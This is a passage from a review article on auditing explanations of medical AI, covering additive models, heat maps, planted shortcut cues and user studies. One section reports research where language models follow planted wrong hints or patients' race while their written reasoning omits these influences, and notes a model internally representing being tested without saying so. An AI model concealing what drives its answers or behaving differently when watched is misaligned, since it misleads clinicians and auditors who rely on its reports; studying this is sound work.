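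In a more recent comparison by Wong and colleagues, the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which uses boosted trees, beat the old logistic regression in all four health systems studied. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This isn't a fair test of whether complex models do better, because Epic also changed the inputs and the label, and the new version was tuned locally. An additive model with the same advantages might have done as well.

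Size is a more serious problem for readable models. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, far too many for a doctor to check, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. This closely resembles a SHAP summary, except that the contributions are exact.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues against using explanations to create trust. Doctors find it hard not to interpret explanations as causal, so they may trust a bad model whose explanations match their beliefs, or reject a good one whose explanations don't. The article instead recommends rigorous validation and studies of how a model affects medical decisions. Others add that doctors already use well-tested treatments even though nobody fully understands how they work.

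The asthma rule is a strong argument against relying on validation alone. It held for both the training and test patients, so it improved the test score. Like the reliance on chest drains, it could also have passed external validation at any hospital that sent patients with asthma to intensive care. Researchers could read the rule, so they found the danger before the trial began. A study of the model's effect on care could also have exposed the danger, but possibly only after some patients with asthma had been sent home.

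For scores with a few dozen inputs, the evidence therefore favours trying an additive model first. The developer can then train an opaque model on the same data and label, and compare the two models' accuracy before giving up the additive model's curves.

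## Does a language model's stated reasoning expose its faults?

A language model can write an explanation in plain words, though it has no short list of inputs or curves to inspect. When asked whether a patient needs a CT scan, it can set out its reasoning, cite a guideline and recommend the scan. A doctor can read that in seconds and may take it for a record of how the model reached its answer.

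A language model's stated reasoning may not expose the model's faults. The model writes one fragment of text at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, but the answer can also depend directly on the question, including details that the reasoning never mentions.

Auditors can examine the reasoning a model writes, the sources it cites and its internal activity. Many recent models write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before a shorter response to the user. The vendors of leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so an outside auditor usually sees only the response and any citations in it. Examining internal activity requires access to the model itself.

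### Testing the reasoning on one patient

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, an auditor changes a detail that should not matter, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Take a hypothetical patient:

*A 42-year-old man has broken his thigh bone in a fall. He rates his pain at 9 out of 10, and paracetamol has not helped. Should he get a stronger painkiller?*

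The answer should be yes. The auditor submits every version 100 times because a model's answer to the same question can vary. The results are invented.

| Version | "No" answers | "No" answers whose reasoning mentions the added detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | – |
| Original, repeated | 8 | – |
| "A 42-year-old white man" | 7 | 0 |
| "A 42-year-old Black man" | 21 | 0 |
| Original plus "I think the answer is no" | 64 | 9 |

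The model refuses the Black patient 14 percentage points more often than the white one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 audits. None of the 21 refusals gives race as a reason. They might cite the risk of addiction instead, which sounds responsible and wouldn't alert a doctor.

About 7 of the 64 refusals with the hint would probably have happened without it, which leaves about 57 due to the hint. Even if all nine mentions of the hint were in those 57 cases, the model's reasoning included the hint in only 16% of them.

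Running the original again shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that audits rarely make this comparison. It cites emergency triage tests in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how many of those changes reflect bias. Age and sex can also be real medical evidence, so a changed answer isn't always a fault.

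### Wrong hints

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's reasoning can leave out a planted cue that determined its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues ran a medical version of this test through the vendors' interfaces in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026). They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right.

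When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, while the other two models' almost never did. A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as authoritative, so the high rates are not very surprising. These omissions are more serious, because a doctor reading the explanation would see a medical argument for the wrong answer and no mention of the hint that led to it.

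A larger study by Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, separates the trace from the response. They used 8,627 questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. They tested two open models, R1-14B and the larger OSS-120B, whose traces anyone can read, and the commercial GPT-5.4, whose trace is hidden. They checked for disclosure in a subset of 1,153 questions.

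| Result | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the fabricated evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Wrong option chosen, among responses that did not mention the assertion | 88% | 72% | 61% |

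The bare assertion was more persuasive and less often disclosed. Attributing it to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, while attributing it to the patient raised it by only 4. This is worrying for hospital use, where a mistaken diagnosis copied from note to note can look like an established fact.

The open models' traces were far more informative than their responses, and mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a small language model read each text and flag answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the corrupted ones using OSS-120B's traces, but at most 32% using any model's responses. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers wrote the small model's guidance after studying the same data. Without that guidance,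 its best result using traces was 46%.

### Reasoning that the answer may not need

An auditor can also change the clinical facts, instead of planting a hint, and check whether the model's reasoning changes to match. For example, in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug.

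The team made such changes to severity, age, sex and negated findings ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"). In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the same answer was usually not an error. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions, and in 98.5% of them neither thought that a different option had clearly become correct. A model might also have taken the new fact into account without mentioning it.

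The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they deleted, cut short or altered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue, and the median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. In the second, they asked nine models to answer without reasoning, and median accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, as distinct from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did drive it.

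Their models could still read the full question, however, and may have solved it afresh when a step was missing. Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment avoids this problem. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it, and did the following:

1. Cut the trace off at a chosen point.
2. Attach the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence.
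3. Let the model finish 30 times and count how often it still gives the wrong answer.
4. Repeat with a later cut.

Any remaining shift towards the wrong answer must come from the reasoning itself. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace for fabricated evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through for bare assertions. The reasoning affected the answer here, although it hid where the error came from.

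This result fits an objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any short account of a decision leaves things out. But an account that omits the defect is of little use to an auditor looking for it, whether or not the account counts as faithful.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a related test, blanking out one at a time the parts of the question that the models had quoted in their reasoning. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They interpret this to mean that many stated reasons had no effect. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used them all. Tests that cover part of an X-ray have the same problem when the image contains two cues and either is enough on its own.

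An auditor should also compare the explanations when the answer stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, pain or willingness to take medicine once it knows the patient's background. These assumptions can end up in the record and affect later care. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that telling models they could decline to guess made them label patients as male or female less often, but differences in their diagnoses remained.

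### Checking the citations

Citations give the auditor something outside the model to check. The auditor splits the answer into separate statements, opens the source cited for each statement and decides whether that source supports it. *MedCite* (2025) grades the support as full, partial or none. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) classifies citation faults, including invented sources, real sources that contradict the claim, irrelevant sources and references too vague to find.

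Software can do much of this checking. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an automated checker agreed with the doctors' consensus on 88.0% of 284 pairs of statements and sources. The doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. The checker needs each source's full text, which is often paywalled or otherwise unavailable.

A correct citation shows that the statement has support, not that the model used the source. One component of MedCite, for example, looks for documents that support a statement already written. A model could recommend against a painkiller because of the patient's race and then cite a genuine guideline on addiction. An auditor who controls which documents the model receives can better test whether it used the guideline by removing it, or reversing its advice, and asking again. An unchanged answer suggests that the model didn't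 depend on the guideline, though it may have learned the same advice in training.

### Looking for race and sex inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's activations can try to find where it represents a patient's race or sex, then change that representation and see how the output changes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) did this on OLMo-7B, an open model, using activation patching, which copies activations from one text into the processing of another. When OLMo-7B invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

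The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and saved the activations for the word "Male" at one middle layer. They then asked the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis and inserted the saved activations at the end of the disease's name. When they at least doubled the strength of the inserted activations, every patient the model described was a man. Race was harder to change because information about it was spread over more layers.

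They then applied patching to hospital summaries of 1,000 patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when patched to treat the patient as female rather than male, and 8.25 points more often when patched to treat the patient as Black rather than white. The racial gap varied a lot across four wordings of the question. Stating the patient's race in the prompt produced a gap of 4.3 points, so an auditor without access to the activations could have found this bias too.

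Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many more readable features. They studied the 2B and 9B versions of Google's open Gemma-2 model. In each, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds or imprisonment.

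The researchers strengthened this feature while the models judged whether 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The prompt made the models state the patient's race, but their reasoning never gave race as a factor. This is strong evidence that the reasoning was incomplete, but weaker evidence that race alone affected the answers. The feature also responds to violence and imprisonment, and those associations may have raised the estimate.

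Labels for such features can also be misleading. One feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new labels from clinical text.

They next tried to reduce the bias by switching off the race feature. This worked on a simple task in which the model invented a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

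| Condition and model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

On more realistic tasks, the same approach largely failed. The models had to judge a patient's risk of these conditions from hospital notes, or decide whether a patient should get pain medication. All five combinations of task and model initially showed a racial difference, although the smaller model favoured Black patients for pain relief. Switching off seven to nine race-related features did not change the gap in three combinations and reduced it slightly in two. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, race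 is mixed up with clinical concepts, so removing one would damage the other.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found a similar spread in three other open models. They asked the models to guess patients' race from clinical-note sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of a few neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of the targeted errors, but neurons linked to indirect cues had less influence. The team did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

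### Translating activations into text

Newer tools skip the list of features and describe the activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from the AI company Anthropic that trains two models together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The training score depends on how close the rebuilt version comes:

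FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and the published tools reach 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic used these tools when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that the model internally represented being tested without stating this in its output.

A description can score well and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares activations and does not check the description's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions sometimes contain false details, but report that the general theme is usually right and that claims that recur across neighbouring words are more reliable. False details matter in a clinical audit because a description that correctly indicates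 a drug allergy but names the wrong drug could lead an auditor to look for a fault that does not exist.

No published study appears to have tested these tools on a clinical system as of early December 2026. The closest work is *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to a model that retrieves medical documents. It has a language model describe each feature, then checks whether the description predicts when the feature will be active in new text. It does not test whether the descriptions reveal a defect.

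### Auditing through a vendor's interface

A hospital that can use a model only through a vendor's interface can't patch activations or train an autoencoder, and usually can't read the trace. It can still run the test from the case of the man with the broken thigh, using its own typical cases and the exact instructions and documents its system sends to the model. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated diagnosis in an earlier note or a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague. The auditor should record the model version and repeat the audit after every update.

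An audit that finds no faults may still have missed rare ones, especially if it tested few cases. If changing a detail alters the model's output in none of n independent cases, the true rate of such changes is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). An audit of 100 cases can therefore miss a fault that affects up to 3% of patients, and 300 cases lower that limit to 1%. Repeating one case 300 times does not lower the limit, because it does not test the model on other patients.

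An open model is only a rough substitute for the commercial product. The three open models that Hu and colleagues studied were similar in size but made different errors about race. Before signing a contract, a hospital can instead ask the vendor for access to the traces or for internal tests on cases that the hospital supplies. Until it gets them, if an explanation doesn't mention race or a planted hint, the hospital should not take that as evidence that the model ignored it.

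## Can explanations find a defect that nobody suspected?

An auditor who changes a patient's race in a prompt already suspects that race affects the answer. Most of the successful audits described so far also started from a suspicion, or from a cue that the researchers had planted. A developer checking a new product often has no particular defect in mind. To find the flaw in the pneumothorax detector, someone would have to realise from its explanations that chest drains were the problem, without having thought of drains before.

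Real products are a poor test of whether this works, because nobody has a complete list of their defects. Researchers therefore create a defect on purpose:

1. Add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a model on them.
2. Train a second model that does not rely on the cue.
3. Add the cue to new images and confirm that it changes the answers of the first model but not the second.
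4. Compare the two models' explanations and ask whether they would alert someone who had never heard of the cue.

### A hospital tag on children's hands

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied this design to three tasks in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One model, trained on 12,282 images, sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and a third recognised dog breeds. The cues were an "MGH" tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the cue marked the pre-puberty stage.

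To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers calculated a spurious score:

score = P(model answers "pre-puberty" with the cue | it gave another answer without the cue)

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and pasting in the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty. Its score is 180 / 200 = 0.90. The researchers called a model defective if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Without this step, a heat map that didn't highlight the tag might be correct, because the model might not rely on the tag.

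They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Each range in the table covers the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and the figure in brackets is for guided backpropagation. An "ideal map" marks only the cue.

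| Maps compared | Desired value | Hand, tag | Knee, tag | Hand, blur | Knee, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: defective model on marked images, against the ideal map | High | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) | 0.13–0.18 (0.31) |
| Unknown cue: defective and sound models, both on unmarked images | Low | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) | 0.22–0.27 (0.67) |
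| False alarm: sound and defective models, both on marked images | Low | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) | 0.33–0.38 (0.58) |
| False alarm: sound model on marked images, against the ideal map | Low | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | – | – |

These maps give some help to an auditor who suspects the tag and has tagged X-rays to test, but a sound model's maps also mark the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was about 0.5 for the sound model and about 0.66 for the defective one, and few people could tell those maps apart by eye. Guided backpropagation was the best method at marking the tag but also the worst for false alarms.

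The maps did badly on blur even when the researchers knew where to look. It is unclear how badly, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

The results for an unknown cue are the hardest to interpret. A high value would mean that the defective model's maps look normal on untagged images. Most values are low, so the maps did differ, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would not reveal the defect. That conclusion is reasonable because maps from two separately trained models can differ a lot even when neither has a planted defect, as Arun and colleagues found for pneumothorax. Auditors also rarely have a defect-free version of the model for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight.

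The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to named concepts. A radiologist marked six parts of the hand and wrist that doctors examine to judge bone age, and these served as concepts. When the researchers used only these anatomical concepts, TCAV's scores for the defective and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the defective models relied on it, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps did.

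Their last method ranks the training images by their influence on a single prediction. It estimates how the model's error on a test image would change if one training image had counted for more:

I(test, train) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

L is the error on an image, ∇L is how that error changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. If nearly all the most influential images for a tagged X-ray also have tags, an auditor may notice the pattern. This worked for all three cues, but only when the test image contained the cue. A common quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. That share went up in the defective models, which wrongly made them look better.

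Software that proposes its own concepts did not solve the problem. One such tool, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests each as a possible concept. Its segmentation separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

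| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants conclusively rejected the defective model only when they had received a warning and saw TCAV scores.

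Among people who had received no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, and the researchers report these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a manager who received such lukewarm advice might well go ahead. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the sound model, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. One-point differences deserve caution because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the defective model higher than the sound one.

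The participants judged a classifier of dog breeds rather than one of X-rays. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. Radiologists might see more quickly that a highlighted tag is irrelevant, but they would have the same difficulty with images that contain no tag.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people shown uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people shown no explanation. In its experiments, 1,150 online participants studied a few explained decisions and then predicted what the classifier would decide for new images. One task used a deliberately biased model that told huskies from wolves.

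### A better result on enlarged hearts

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays from CheXpert. They planted a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with cardiomegaly and in none of those without it. The test images contained the cue in the same proportions, so the AUC rose with the contamination and was almost perfect at 100%.

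They compared six methods. Five explained a standard ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, a counterfactual generator called Gifsplanation, SHAP applied to regions of the image, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one image. The sixth was Attri-Net, the classifier that makes its decision from its own counterfactual maps. The main measure was confounder sensitivity:

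sensitivity = (cue pixels among the map's top 10%) / (all cue pixels)

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 320 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.8. A random map would average 0.1. The researchers used only images in which the cue changed the diagnosis. They also checked whether the map changed when they added the cue.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on the two measures. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of its regions and a long thin line does not. Attri-Net was the most consistent across the three cues. Guided backpropagation marked the cue about equally often whether or not the model relied on it.

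Sun also led the development of Attri-Net, so an independent comparison would be welcome. Attri-Net's maps explain a different classifier from the one the other methods explained, so some of its advantage may come from what the classifier behind its maps learned.

### Evidence that people can't see

Heat maps may contain signs of a defect that people fail to recognise. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human judge with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then had to label the remaining 30 of each as defective or sound. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

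The judge did far better than the people in the 2022 user study. With Integrated Gradients maps, it scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one collection of shapes and at least 0.98 on the second. Across both collections, it scored 0.68 to 0.89 with influential training images and 0.57 to 0.74 with extracted concepts. On the second collection, it could identify the defective models from heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the picture had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class, and a person would see nothing unusual in the map.

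Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measures used for the hand and knee X-rays. They invented two heat map methods, one perfect and one that produced pure noise. The perfect method scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure and the noise scored 0.965, but their EDS values were 0.82 and 0.51. Similarity scores can therefore be close even when methods differ greatly in usefulness, at least on simple pictures like these.

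But the judge had learned from 70 models with exactly the same planted defect, so this was not really a test of finding an unknown cue. A developer can't assemble such a collection for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The result does show that a person's failure to notice anything in a map is weak evidence that the map contains no information.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net, and Sun and colleagues did not test TCAV or Integrated Gradients. Both groups tested guided backpropagation and found that it highlights the cue even when the model does not rely on it.

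A larger difference is whether the auditor sees the cue. The cardiomegaly study scored maps of images that contained the cue, and the software was given the pixels to check. This corresponds to the known-cue test on hand X-rays, where heat maps also did fairly well. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) has the same limitation. Its method looks for the parts of training images that influenced a prediction, and its shortcut test uses photographs of ships that already contain the planted patch.

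In a real audit, the cue may be rare. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays contain it, an auditor who looks at 30 random maps has a 55% chance of seeing no example (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 maps. The auditor must also request the map for the output that the cue affects. In the bone-age model, the tag counted towards "pre-puberty", so Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for that class.

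How the cue looks also matters. A tag has a clear outline and a fixed place, whereas blur covers the whole background and doesn't look like an object. When Cardozo and colleagues' judge used heat maps of the first collection of shapes, it also did worse with noise than with a square or stripe.

Finally, the studies differed in how they judged explanations. Under a formula, a map can get a perfect score for highlighting a tag, but a person has to notice the highlight, recognise the tag as irrelevant and be willing to reject the product. Of the three studies, only the user study tested all of these steps.

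### Bright objects attract heat maps

False alarms have received less attention than missed defects, but a recent experiment suggests that they are a serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. A third version had no watermarks.

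The first model had learned the shortcut. Its AUC fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. For all three kinds of model, pixels in the watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent.

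The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the model was trained on the first or second version of the data explained only 2% to 3%. A highlighted watermark therefore revealed almost nothing about whether the model used it as a shortcut. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any model, produced similar pictures.

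Some of the highlighting may be justified, because the watermarks did affect the output of the model that had never seen them. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when they appeared on half of the photographs. The same reason doesn't apply to the model trained with uninformative watermarks, which had an AUC of 0.89 with or without them.

The effect also depended on how the software stored brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the scale without changing how the pictures looked, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, gradient-based SHAP and one other method gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. The same problem is likely with X-rays, because metal tags and many tubes appear on them as bright, sharp-edged objects, but the researchers tested only everyday photographs.

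Suppose that one in five models relies on hospital tags, and that maps highlight the tag in 95% of those models and 90% of the others. Seeing the tag highlighted then raises the probability that a model relies on it from 20% to only 21%. Swapping or covering the tag and checking whether the model's score changes would be far more informative.

### Searching without a suspect

Some newer methods look for patterns across many images, so the auditor doesn't have to notice the cue in a single map. The best evidence that they can reveal an unplanned cue comes from Delzer and Bender, who tested SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps. One of their datasets contained microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals. The hospitals' images had different colour tints, and the data were arranged so that the tint predicted cancer. In one version, SpRAy instead grouped some images by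 a black bar across part of the picture, which happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. It also sometimes grouped photographs of faces by background colour when the intended cue was the person's sex.

The black bar stood out so much that the researchers could not isolate the tint they had planted in that version of the data. They also did not check whether the model relied on the bar.

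SpRAy struggled badly with complex cues. It gave consistently good results only on the simplest dataset, coloured squares on light or dark backgrounds, and four of the nine dataset versions gave no usable groups. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have reproduced the results. Most of the training sets had 800 images, of which as few as eight broke the pattern.

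Counterfactual images were more successful. One repair method in the same study generates altered images that change the model's answer, and an expert judges whether the disease itself has changed. If the model now predicts cancer but the expert still sees healthy tissue, the alteration has exposed a mistake. The expert needs to recognise the disease but doesn't have to guess which shortcut the model has learned. The method then adds these images to the training data with the correct label.

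This worked on a shortcut that nobody had planted. In microscope images of ovarian follicles, the model had to judge maturity, which depends on the layers of cells. Larger follicles were usually more mature, so the model could rely on size instead. Retraining with the altered images raised average accuracy across the four combinations of size and maturity from 72.5% to 83.9%. For the tissue images, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% in one version and stayed at 75.4% in the other. However, the tests used a model trained on balanced data in place of a human expert, and balancing the data required knowing about the shortcut. A human expert would have to judge thousands of images.

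Janizek and colleagues found the ink marks on skin lesions through visual concept ranking, which they compare to genetic studies that scan the whole genome instead of testing one favoured gene. In 800 tests with planted features, the method's scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effect of changing the feature. The scores can therefore suggest which features to investigate, but they aren't enough to confirm that a model relies on any one of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses the related problem of unknown cues that may also vary from image to image.

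None of these newer studies repeated the 2022 test of showing explanations to people who did not know about a planted cue. The "unsuspected" column below therefore relies mostly on individual discoveries rather than measured detection rates. It also draws on methods and cases from earlier sections.

| Method | Suspected, small visible cue | Suspected, diffuse or invisible cue | Unsuspected defect | False alarms |
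|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat maps | Often found if the image contains the cue | Poor on blur | People did not reject the defective model | Frequent |
| Grad-CAM | Can miss small objects | Cannot separate overlapping cues | No blinded test | Little tested |
| SHAP on image regions | Very good on a tag, weaker on thin lines | Not tested | No blinded test | Frequent for the gradient-based version |
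| TCAV | Found tag and stripes | Missed blur | Not found unless someone names the concept | Few in the X-ray test, but a badly fitted concept can cause them |
| Influential training images | Found if the test image contains the cue | Found blur on the same condition | People did not reject the defective model | People also trusted the sound model less |
| Counterfactual images | Found lettering on X-rays | Found a colour tint | Experts found the tint without a prior suspicion | Depend on the generator; a revised version ignored an irrelevant red dot |
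| Attri-Net | Most consistent across three cues | Not tested | No blinded test | Its maps often mark areas outside the disease |
| SpRAy | Found simple cues | Unreliable on tints | Found a black bar, reliance unconfirmed | Groups may reflect harmless features |
| Visual concept ranking | Works for most features, but not position | Works for colour | Found ink marks, later confirmed | Wrong direction in 8% of planted tests |
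| Sparse autoencoder read by a language model | Found chest drains | Not tested | Found drains without a prompt naming them as the cue | No error rate reported |
| OSCAR | Needs a recorded attribute | Found reliance on patients' sex | Cannot search for an unnamed attribute | Near zero signal for balanced models |
| Additive model for patient records | Asthma rule visible in its curve | Not applicable | Found odd patterns for lung disease and chest pain | Curves are exact, but their medical meaning needs judgement |
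| Language model's stated reasoning | Often omits a planted hint | Did not mention race | Silence is weak evidence of safety | Little tested |

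## Would ordinary testing find the same defects?

Ordinary testing found the chest-drain shortcut, through a radiologist's review of one model's errors and without a heat map.

In ordinary testing, the auditor varies the patients, the hospital or the image and records how the model's output changes. These tests measure behaviour directly, so they avoid some of the false alarms that heat maps produced in the planted-defect experiments. Their main weakness is that someone usually has to decide in advance what to vary.

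### New hospitals and smaller groups

External validation exposed the pneumonia model that had learned to tell hospitals apart, but it is less likely to expose a reliance on drains. A drop in the score could come from a shortcut, a different scanner or a different mix of patients, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The test hospital should resemble the places where doctors will use the system. Muhumuza and Kalenzi point out that X-ray models for tuberculosis and pneumonia screening typically move from well-equipped referral centres to district hospitals and mobile units, which have different machines and mark their images differently. Testing such a model at a second referral centre would reveal little about how it performs in district hospitals and mobile units.

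For subgroup testing, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attributes that most studies already record, such as age and sex, from task-specific ones, such as a drain on an X-ray. Someone usually has to label the task-specific attributes by hand, though not always a radiologist. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) published drain labels for some pneumothorax images in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. Pedersen and colleagues used a set in which non-experts had labelled 3,709 X-rays.

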